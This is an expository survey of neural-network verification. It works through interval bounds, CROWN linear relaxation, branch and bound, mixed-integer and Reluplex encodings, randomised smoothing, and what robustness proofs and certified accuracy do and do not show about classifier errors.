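Most tools turn the question around and look for a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition and violates the output condition. A claim about every input is false exactly when at least one input breaks it, so nothing is lost. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the two forms as

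∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))  and  ∃x ∈ X: ¬ψ(f(x)),

where X is the set of inputs, f is the network and ψ is the output condition. The form on the right is a list of constraints on one unknown input. Computer scientists already had good software for deciding whether such a list has a solution.

The verdicts take their names from that software. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input meets all the constraints, so there is no counterexample and the property holds on the whole region. "Satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists, and the tool returns one. These terms are easy to misread because a satisfiable query means the property fails.

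*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the annual competition for verification tools, which follows the same convention. Each task consists of a network, a specification that describes what would count as a counterexample, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but no comparably quick test can confirm that none exists.

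A tool can also return "unknown" or run out of time, which earns no points. Neither outcome shows whether the property holds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a breast-cancer classifier with nine inputs to illustrate how a verifier finds which inputs can each change by up to 0.6 without changing the label. The verifier proved that the label stays the same when the first five inputs vary, and also when the eighth varies along with them. It timed out on the first five and the seventh, and found a counterexample when the first five, the seventh and the eighth all varied. The proof for the first five and the eighth therefore doesn't extend to the larger region that includes the seventh, and the query that timed out remains open.

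### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness, which means that the classifier gives one label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. If y(x) is the label of x, the condition is y(x') = y(x) for every x' in the epsilon-ball around x. The box above is the epsilon-ball around (0.85, 0.5) with epsilon = 0.1. The network labels its centre positive, so proving g ≥ 0 on the box proves local robustness there. (Whether the shared label is also the right one is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

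When a classifier has more than two labels, proving robustness means showing that the current label's score stays above every other score throughout the region. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this as a series of minimisations, in which the tool finds a lower bound on the current label's score minus each competitor's. A digit classifier has nine such differences. If all nine lower bounds are positive, the network is robust on the region, whereas a counterexample needs to make only one of the differences negative.

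A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Completeness matters too, because a verifier that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but proves nothing.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers by the set of outputs each one considers. A complete verifier considers exactly the outputs that the network can produce from the region. An incomplete verifier considers a larger, simpler set that contains them. If the larger set includes no forbidden output, the property holds. If it does include one, the incomplete verifier can't decide, because the network may never produce that output. Tjeng and colleagues add that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves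 some queries open, though allowing more time can settle more of them. These definitions assume exact arithmetic, and a later section covers the effects of rounding errors.

### Interval bounds

In 2016, Huang and colleagues replaced the continuous region with a finite set of small steps and searched all of them. Their guarantee holds only if the search misses no change of label between neighbouring steps. Bounding methods don't need this assumption, because they calculate limits that hold for every point in the region.

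The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the lower limits are W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the upper limits are W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The lower limit thus multiplies each positive weight by its input's smallest value and each negative weight by its input's largest value.

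In the box with x1 from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, the sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.15 and 1.55, and so does h1. The difference x1 - 0.9 lies between -0.15 and 0.05. The ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.05. The smallest possible value of g = h1 - 6\*h2 - 1 combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2:

1.15 - 6 × 0.05 - 1 = -0.15.

The bound is below zero, so the method can't rule out a negative label and the result is inconclusive.

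It is too pessimistic because it combines values that never occur together. h1 is 1.15 only when x1 is 0.75, and h2 is 0.05 only when x1 is 0.95. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simpler example. If x1 and x2 both lie between -1 and 1, then x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 each lie between -2 and 2. Adding those two intervals gives a range from -4 to 4, but the two expressions sum to 2\*x1, which always lies between -2 and 2.

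### Linear relaxation

A tighter method tracks how each bound depends on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN. CROWN bounds every unit from above and below with straight lines and combines them into one linear bound on the output.

Let z be the pre-activation of a ReLU unit, the number that enters the ReLU, and suppose that z lies between l and u on the region. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs z. Both cases are already linear. The unit is undecided if l is negative and u is positive, because the graph of the ReLU then has a bend inside the range. The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) passes above the bend, which gives the upper bound

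ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

Any line a\*z with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To bound the output from below, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, since a larger value of that unit lowers the output. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the inputs. This function is easy to minimise over a box, because each input is set to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

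In the running example, only h2 is undecided, with l = -0.15 and u = 0.05. Its upper line is

h2 ≤ 0.05 × (x1 - 0.9 + 0.15) / 0.2 = 0.25(x1 - 0.75).

Putting this into g gives

g ≥ x1 + x2 - 1 - 1.5(x1 - 0.75) = x2 - 0.5\*x1 + 0.125.

The right-hand side is smallest when x1 = 0.95 and x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.05. So g is at least 0.05 everywhere in the box, and the network labels the whole box positive. Intervals failed on the same query because they bound h1 and h2 separately, while the linear bound accounts for both depending on x1.

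Zhang and colleagues use such bounds to find the largest epsilon the method can certify around an input. They try a value, raise it if the proof succeeds or lower it if the proof fails, and repeat until the answer is precise enough. Around (0.85, 0.5), the interval bound on g is 0.65 - 8\*epsilon for epsilon near 0.1, so it certifies a radius of up to about 0.081. The linear bound is 0.65 - 6\*epsilon and certifies up to about 0.108. This is also the true limit, because slightly larger balls contain inputs the network labels negative.

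In larger networks, the linear bound is usually below the true limit. On a network for handwritten digits with four layers of 1,024 units, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00997, compared with 0.00823 for an older method that required both lines to have the same slope. CROWN took about 3.6 seconds per image. For m layers of n units each, the computation grows as m²n³, which is manageable. A network of more than 10,000 units took about a minute on a single processor core.

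The advantage over intervals increases with depth, since each layer of interval arithmetic loses more of the relationships between units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this loss when they split the calculation across two processors and used intervals for some of the units inside the network. The final bounds moved by between 2.5 and 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, and by more than 700 with six layers. The bounds were still valid, but bounds that loose would rarely prove anything.

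### Branch and bound

A linear relaxation can fail even when the property is true. Take the thin box with x1 from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0 to 0.08, and suppose we want to show that the network labels all of it negative. This requires an upper bound on g, so h2 needs its lower line. Since u = 0.05 is smaller than |l| = 0.15, CROWN chooses the slope 0, which gives h2 ≥ 0 and

g ≤ x1 + x2 - 1 ≤ 0.95 + 0.08 - 1 = 0.03.

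The bound is just above zero, so the result is inconclusive. But the ReLU is undecided only because the box extends to both sides of x1 = 0.9, and the box can be cut there:

- For x1 up to 0.9, the unit outputs 0. Then g = x1 + x2 - 1, which is at most 0.9 + 0.08 - 1 = -0.02.
- For x1 from 0.9, the unit outputs x1 - 0.9. Then g = x2 - 5\*x1 + 4.4, which is at most 0.08 - 4.5 + 4.4 = -0.02.

Both halves are negative throughout, which proves the property. (Some of the inputs in the box, such as (0.95, 0.08), ought to be positive, so here the verifier has proved that the network is consistent and partly wrong.)

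De Palma and colleagues describe the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It searches for a counterexample, using a gradient attack for instance, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it takes a subproblem off the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property there, the subproblem is resolved. If not, the verifier splits it in two and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds on the whole region.

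The same cut, applied to the box with x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, shows that the earlier bound was exact. The minimum of g is 0.15 for x1 up to 0.9 and 0.05 for larger x1. The network reaches 0.05 at (0.95, 0.4), so no method could prove a higher bound.

Verifiers can split the inputs or the units. In the examples above, both give the same split, because h2 depends only on x1. Splitting the input region works well when there are few inputs, since linear bounds become tighter as the region shrinks. Everett describes a way to choose which parts to split when looking for the range of possible outputs. The program first runs the network on random inputs and records the outputs. It then stops splitting any part of the region whose computed bounds lie inside the recorded range, because splitting that part further can't change the answer. Splitting inputs quickly becomes impractical for images, because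 halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

Splitting on a unit instead creates one subproblem where its pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. De Palma and colleagues split on units for high-dimensional inputs, where doing so is more effective. With n undecided units there are at most 2^n combinations, and the network is linear in each. Branch and bound is therefore complete if it solves these final linear problems exactly.

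Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the slope of each lower line by gradient steps. For the thin box, a slope of 1/6 gives h2 ≥ (x1 - 0.9)/6 and so g ≤ x2 - 0.1, which is at most -0.02 and proves the property without any split. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, β-CROWN then builds the conditions from each split into the bound, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

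### Exact encodings

Another way to get a complete verifier is to write the entire network as constraints and give them to a solver. In mixed-integer programming, the constraints are linear, but some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided unit a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If the unit has pre-activation z between l and u, its output h has to satisfy

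h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u\*d,  h ≤ z - l(1 - d).

When d = 1, the constraints force h = z and z ≥ 0. When d = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly.

For the box with x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, a counterexample would also have to make g negative. If d = 0, this requires x1 + x2 < 1, but the sum is at least 1.15. If d = 1, it requires x2 < 5\*x1 - 4.4, but the right-hand side is at most 0.35 and x2 is at least 0.4. Both cases are impossible, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable".

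Letting each switch d in the encoding take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, turns the exact problem into a linear relaxation. The largest permitted h then lies where the two upper limits meet, at d = (z - l)/(u - l), and equals u(z - l)/(u - l), which is the same upper line as before.

Tjeng and colleagues got much of their speed from avoiding switches. They computed interval bounds first and used a slower, tighter method only for units that were still undecided. They also computed the bounds over the epsilon-ball instead of over all possible images. On one digit classifier with epsilon = 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average and explored no branches for at least half of the images. When they used bounds for all possible images, the average rose to 58 seconds and about 650 branches. With the full method, they settled every test image for a digit classifier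 at epsilon = 0.1. They found a wrongly labelled image in the ball for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved that there was none for the rest. That classifier's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a proved ball, was 95.62 percent.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that keeps a tentative value for every variable and repairs the values that break a constraint. Reluplex stores the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and allows h to differ temporarily from ReLU(z). It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

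The box with x1 from 0.84 to 1 and x2 from 0.42 to 0.58 shows why the search sometimes has to split. Suppose we look for an input where g is at most -0.1, and the search has reached (0.84, 0.42). There z = -0.06, h = 0 and g = 0.26, which is too high. The search can lower g to -0.1 by raising h to 0.06, but then h no longer equals ReLU(z). Moving x1 to 0.96 repairs this by raising z to 0.06, but it also raises g, so h has to go up to 0.08 to compensate. Moving x1 to 0.98 repairs the ReLU again, and h has to rise to 0.083. The mismatch shrinks each time but never disappears. After five repairs, the search splits on the unit and takes the case where the unit is on. In that case h equals z, and the remaining linear problem has the exact solution (0.984, 0.42).

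Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The first test used eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Of four general constraint solvers, two solved none of the queries and the others solved two each, while a linear programming solver solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Realistic properties took longer. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four, after a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits.

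### A counterexample without the triangle

Every input in the box with x1 from 0.84 to 1 and x2 from 0.42 to 0.58 should be labelled positive, because x1 + x2 is at least 1.26. The network labels the centre (0.92, 0.5) correctly, but part of the error triangle lies inside the box.

Interval bounds show that g is at least -0.34, and the linear relaxation raises this lower bound to -0.18. A negative lower bound doesn't prove the property false, because the relaxation could be too loose, so the verifier has to find an input where g is negative. It can start with the point where the linear bound is smallest, (1, 0.42). Running the network there gives g = -0.18, so the property is false.

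Another tool might return (1, 0.5), where g = -0.1, or (0.97, 0.43), where g = -0.02. All three answers are correct, but none describes the triangle. The errors fill 12.5 percent of this box, in a four-sided region along its right edge with corners at (0.964, 0.42), (1, 0.42), (1, 0.58) and (0.996, 0.58). A later section describes how a user can map this region with repeated queries on smaller boxes.

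A counterexample also proves only that the network violates the specification. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and found violations in 35 networks. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. Someone still has to determine a counterexample's reference label to find out whether it belongs to the error set.

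### How hard a query can be

Theory helps explain why complete verifiers can be very slow. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A computer can quickly check a "yes" answer to a problem in NP once it has the right evidence, which for a verification query is a counterexample. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

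The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which contains three true-or-false variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one item in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one subtraction computes a negation as 1 - x. One ReLU unit computes a clause with items q1, q2 and q3 as

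y = 1 - ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3),

which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if all are false. The network adds up the results of its n clauses. An input that makes this sum equal to n is a solution of the formula, so a fast and complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

But network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof must also exclude the values in between. The expression Katz and colleagues published for this also accepts 0.5, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. Requiring x - ReLU(2x - 1) to be 0 fixes this, because that expression equals the smaller of x and 1 - x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

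The result concerns the worst case. As far as anyone knows, every complete verifier will take exponentially long on some queries. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. CROWN avoids exponential running time because it is allowed to answer "unknown". The theorem also implies that every false property has a short, easily checked counterexample, while some true properties have no short proof unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

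An ordinary query can still be easy, because over a small region many units stay on or stay off for every input and need no split. This let Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. But their verifier timed out on one 300-unit network when the property covered a large region. The difficulty of a query therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how many units remain undecided and the margin by which the property holds. Still, De Palma and colleagues report that finding even one counterexample can become infeasible for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, and that verifiers routinely run into their time limits.

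### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for any of these methods, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee about a different classifier, built from the original network. This smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise for each input value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

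Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a straight-line distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the input only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the majority can't suddenly reverse. This holds for any network, whatever its size or structure.

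Since p is unknown, the user has to estimate it from samples, using the kind of confidence bound described in the previous section. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.1, this certifies a radius of about 0.25. There is a 0.1 percent chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate, whereas a sound verifier has no such chance of error.

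The certificate also doesn't carry over to the original network. At (0.9, 0.2), the small network has g = 0.1 and correctly classifies the point as positive. With σ = 0.1, however, the network labels only about 37 percent of the noisy copies positive, so the smoothed classifier labels the point negative. Smoothing moves the border between the labels, and the smoothed classifier has its own error set.

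### The verdicts and the error set

The table assumes a query about whether a classifier gives one required label to a whole region.

| Verdict | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable (proved) | No input in the region gets another label. If the required label is right for every input there, the region contains no errors. | Whether the label is right, and everything outside the region |
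| Satisfiable (counterexample) | At least one input in the region gets another label. It is an error if the required label is right for that input. | How many other inputs fail, where they are, and how often they occur in use |
| Unknown or timeout | Nothing about the error set | Whether the property holds |
| Smoothing certificate | With the stated confidence, the smoothed classifier gives one label to every input within the certified radius. | Whether that label is right, and any error of the original network |

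## Choosing the region and the property to prove

Before running a verifier, someone has to choose a region of inputs and a property that must hold for all of them. These choices determine how much a proof shows about errors. For example, local robustness requires only that the label stay the same inside a ball around a given input, so a network can satisfy it by giving every input in the ball the same wrong label.

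### Constant labels and correct labels

The small network does this around (0.98, 0.2). The ball of points within 0.01 of it in each coordinate has x1 between 0.97 and 0.99 and x2 between 0.19 and 0.21. The second hidden unit is active throughout the ball, so g = x2 - 5\*x1 + 4.4. The largest value of g there is 0.21 - 4.85 + 4.4 = -0.24, so the network labels every point negative and a verifier can prove local robustness. But x1 + x2 is at least 1.16 everywhere in the ball, so every point should be positive and the network misclassifies all the inputs the proof covers.

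With epsilon = 0.01, the proof succeeds around every point of the error triangle where x2 is below 5\*x1 - 4.46, which is 81 percent of the triangle's area. A large certified radius is not evidence of correctness either. The proof succeeds for any epsilon below 0.05 around (0.98, 0.2), which the network misclassifies, but fails as soon as epsilon exceeds 0.005 around (0.5, 0.51), which it classifies correctly.

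Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, distinguish two properties called robustness. Standard robustness limits how far the network's output may move when the input moves by at most epsilon. Classification robustness requires the network to give the true label to every input in that epsilon-ball, and most verification research on classifiers uses this version. Under classification robustness, if the query around (0.98, 0.2) requires "positive", the centre of the ball is already a counterexample. But someone has to supply the label, and inputs that arrive while a classifier is in use don't come with one.

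Some properties can expose an error without any reference label. Under the rule for the unit square, raising x1 can never turn a positive input into a negative one. The network labels (0.90, 0.2) positive and (0.96, 0.2) negative, so at least one of these labels must be wrong, even if we don't know which. Ladner and colleagues describe similar monotonicity queries for networks that estimate how many records a database search will return or predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Such a query compares the network's outputs on two inputs, so an engineer needs to know only which way the true answer can change between them, rather than the answer itself.

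### When the right label changes inside the ball

A label that is correct at the centre of a ball may not be correct throughout it. In the ball around (0.5, 0.52) with epsilon = 0.03, the centre should be positive, but the inputs in one corner, where x1 + x2 falls below 1, should be negative. That corner makes up 22 percent of the ball. The small network applies the rule exactly in this part of the square, so it makes no errors in the ball but fails the robustness query. A classifier that labels inputs positive whenever x1 + x2 is at least 0.95 passes the query but is wrong on 22 percent of the ball.

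Jacobsen, Tramèr and their colleagues called inputs of this kind invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier's label stays the same when the true label changes. They made small changes to images of digits that led human labellers to see a different digit. Classifiers with proved robustness kept the old label, as the proof guaranteed they would, even though it was now wrong.

The danger grows with the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 0.5, every ball contains the same plain grey image, because each pixel can reach 0.5 from anywhere in its range. A classifier that labels two images differently then cannot be robust around both. Changes of 2/255 per pixel are hard to see, so they will rarely alter what a clear photograph shows, but they may alter what an already ambiguous one shows.

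### Certified accuracy is a test score

Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by verifying the ball around each image in a test set and reporting the certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report this figure for six image classifiers, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images come from CIFAR-10 and from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. All six networks had undergone certified training, which adjusts a network's parameters so that proofs about it succeed more often.

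| Test images | Epsilon | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
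| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The narrower CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 labels 5,719 of the 10,000 images correctly, and the verifier proved the ball around 3,549 of them. It ran out of time on at most 134 of the other 2,170, so at least 2,036 correctly classified images have another image within 8/255 that gets a different label. The table doesn't show how many of the 4,281 misclassified images are in balls where every point gets the same wrong label, like the ball around (0.98, 0.2).

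The choice of epsilon also affects accuracy on unaltered images, because engineers train these networks for a particular radius. The same design misclassifies 1,646 such images when trained for 2/255 and 4,281 when trained for 8/255.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) defines certified accuracy as an average over the distribution of labelled inputs. A test set only estimates that average, so the estimate has all the limits of ordinary testing. A certified accuracy of 35.49 percent on 10,000 images has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34.6 to 36.4 percent, which applies only to images drawn from the same distribution. Existing models lost accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. Certified accuracy could fall in the same way, because proofs for the old photographs don't guarantee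 results on new ones.

There is roughly a 35.49 percent chance that the network labels a new photograph correctly and that a verifier could prove the label stays the same throughout the ball around it. None of the 3,549 existing proofs applies to the new photograph. An engineer could run the verifier on it, but without a reference label she would prove only that the network gives the same label throughout the ball, not that the label is correct.

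A low certified accuracy isn't evidence of errors, either. A classifier that applies the correct rule, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, everywhere on the unit square makes no errors, but its label changes inside the ball around any point where x1 + x2 is within 2\*epsilon of 1. Under the uniform distribution, its certified accuracy is therefore (1 - 2\*epsilon)², which is 96 percent for epsilon = 0.01 and 64 percent for epsilon = 0.1.

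Zhang and Sun study a related limit when the labels are uncertain. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier must sometimes be wrong about such images, and statisticians call its error rate the Bayes error. Requiring one label throughout a ball in effect blurs the distribution of each category over the size of the ball, so the categories overlap more and the Bayes error rises. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49 percent, and report that the best published result rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023.

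That bound very probably refers to a radius of about 2/255, since even the 2026 networks reach only about 35 percent at 8/255. If so, the 66.04 percent in the table is within 1.5 points of the supposed maximum. The bound relies on an estimate of the distribution of photographs, and a single network that clearly exceeded the bound would show that the estimate was wrong.

### How much of the input space the balls cover

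A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and a ball with epsilon = 8/255 spans at most 16/255 of the range of each. Ten thousand such balls therefore fill at most

10,000 × (16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^-3690

of the cube of all possible images.

Volume is a poor measure of coverage, so the number is less damning than it looks. Nearly all of the cube consists of static, which has no reference label and which users don't submit. Volume is also too sensitive to the radius. Doubling epsilon multiplies the volume of a ball by up to 2^3072, or about 10^925, but may add no more photographs. A region can also matter even if it has no volume. For example, if all of a user's two-dimensional inputs have x1 = 0.5, they lie on a line with zero area, and proofs that cover this line cover all her inputs.

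A more useful measure is the probability that an input from the operational distribution falls inside a certified ball. For photographs this probability is also tiny, because a new photograph would have to match an old one to within 8 brightness levels in all 3,072 values. An engineer could estimate it by checking n new photographs against the balls. If none falls inside, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n. Because almost no new photograph will fall inside a certified ball, claims about new photographs must rest on the sampling argument behind the accuracy figures.

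### Global robustness

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) proposes a property that covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on a test set. A network is δ-globally robust for a label if no permitted change alters the network's answer on any input that gets this label with confidence δ or more. Confidence is the amount by which the chosen label's score exceeds the next highest score. Inputs with lower confidence are exempt because every classifier that uses at least two labels has some inputs so close to the border between labels that a permitted change alters the answer. The task is to find the smallest δ for which the property holds.

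For the small network, the confidence is the distance of g from zero. Suppose each coordinate may change by 0.01. In the strip where x1 exceeds 0.9, raising x1 by 0.01 lowers g by 0.05, and lowering x2 by 0.01 lowers g by 0.01. The total drop of 0.06 is the largest possible anywhere, so the smallest δ for the positive label is 0.06. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that an input labelled negative keeps its label if its confidence is above 0.06.

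This one statement applies everywhere in the square, but it exempts more points than it needs to. About 12 percent of the square is exempt because the confidence there is below 0.06, while only about 5 percent is close enough to the network's border for a change of 0.01 to alter the label. The steep part of the network near the right edge determines the threshold for the whole square. The statement also doesn't rule out errors. At (0.98, 0.2), the network is wrong with a confidence of 0.3, five times the threshold.

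The calculation takes a lot of computation on realistic networks. VHAGaR, a tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program in which the input is unknown. It raises a lower bound by finding confidently classified inputs whose label changes, and reduces an upper bound by proof. With three hours per problem, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier. In one case, VHAGaR closed the gap completely, finding how confident a digit classifier must be that an image shows a 2 before blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the middle can no longer change the answer to a 3. Methods that sampled inputs found only lower bounds, about a third of the true value. VHAGaR's result covers only that pair of labels and that kind of change.

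The guarantee also covers meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of meaningful images. Including noise keeps the guarantee valid for real photographs, but it can make the threshold too strict, because a noise image that no camera would produce may determine δ.

### Rules about physical inputs

The label problem is smaller where inputs have a physical meaning and experts can write down what must not happen. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right) and chooses the one with the lowest score. Ladner and colleagues list ten rules for these networks. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

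Flinkow and colleagues point out that such rules rarely prescribe a single answer. If another aircraft is dangerously close, the rule forbids "clear of conflict" and allows any of the four turns. An engineer can write such a rule without knowing the best turn for every position. But a proof excludes only the forbidden answer, so the network may still turn left where it should turn right.

For the small network, a rule of this kind might be "if x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 is at least 0.6, answer positive". In this region g is at least 0.6 - 5 + 4.4 = 0, so the rule holds. The rule also agrees with the reference labels, so the proof shows that the network makes no errors in this region, which is 4 percent of the square. With an x2 threshold of 0.3, the rule still agrees with the reference labels, but the network violates it at (1, 0.3), where g is -0.3. Both results are directly about errors,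 because the label comes from the rule and not from the network.

The rule can be wrong, of course, as Katz and colleagues found with their expectation about distant aircraft.

When a network has few inputs, the region can be the entire range of possible states. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of control tasks with two to six inputs in which two safety conditions must hold for every state within stated limits. Covering the whole range removes the need to choose test points. Doing so is far harder for images, because most combinations of pixel values don't depict anything.

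### Sets of images with a meaning

An engineer can describe the images that a particular change in the scene would produce, instead of letting every pixel vary independently. Two of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report do this. One joins a digit classifier to a generative network, which generates slanted versions of a digit from a few numbers that control the slant. The verifier lets those numbers vary within a ball and checks the label of every digit that network can generate from them.

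The other concerns a camera moving in a room. The permitted movement is about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The query bounds each pixel by the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement, then lets all the pixels vary independently within those bounds. The resulting set contains every image from the movement and many that no camera position would produce.

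In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) studied a network that estimates the distance to a lane marking from a 16 × 16 black-and-white image taken from a car. Its output is a number rather than a label. They trained a second, generative network, the decoder, to generate the image for a given distance and angle of the car. They then connected the decoder to the first network and asked whether the estimate stays within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the decoder. The region is a set of true distances and angles, so every input in it comes with the correct distance for checking the estimate.

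They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property in 218 of them (55 percent), found a counterexample in 56 and couldn't decide 126. The run took 208 hours for networks with no more than 64 units in a layer. Each counterexample is a position of the car, such as close to the line and turned slightly to one side, which is much easier to interpret than a list of altered pixels.

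All of this holds only for images that the decoder generates. If it generates the wrong image for a position, a proof for that cell may not apply to a real camera, and a counterexample may describe a mistake that the network would never make on the road. Serrano and colleagues trained the decoder on 10,000 simulator images. The similarity between its images and the originals was 0.823, where 1 means identical. That score is an average, and a proof about the real camera would need a limit on the mismatch in every cell.

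### Steering through blends of clear and degraded images

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) built their regions from images of the same view under two conditions. Their networks steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, so the output condition concerns a steering angle rather than a label. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban main road, each with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and under a low sun that left the road in shadow.

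At each of many positions along the road, the simulator produced a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same camera position. The region contains all the blends

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded - x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Only the strength s is unknown, so the verifier handles one variable instead of thousands of independent pixels. It divided the range of s into 16 pieces and computed linear bounds on how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues averaged this deviation over the whole route because they reasoned that a brief jerk of the wheel matters less than a steady pull to one side. They then compared the average with a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees, the steady error that would carry the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour.

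The researchers also had every network drive in the simulator. Excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, they tested twelve combinations of network and condition. Simulation and verification agreed in ten. The verifier certified five in which the car stayed in its lane and did not certify the five in which it left. In the other two, the urban-road network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it.

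The two refusals result from the size of the region. The verifier lets s take a different value at each of the 133 positions on that road, as if the fog's density changed from one image to the next. Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of strengths that pushed the average deviation to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so loose bounds didn't cause the refusals. However, no single strength applied along the whole road pushed the deviation past the tolerance, and the simulator can't produce fog that varies in this way.

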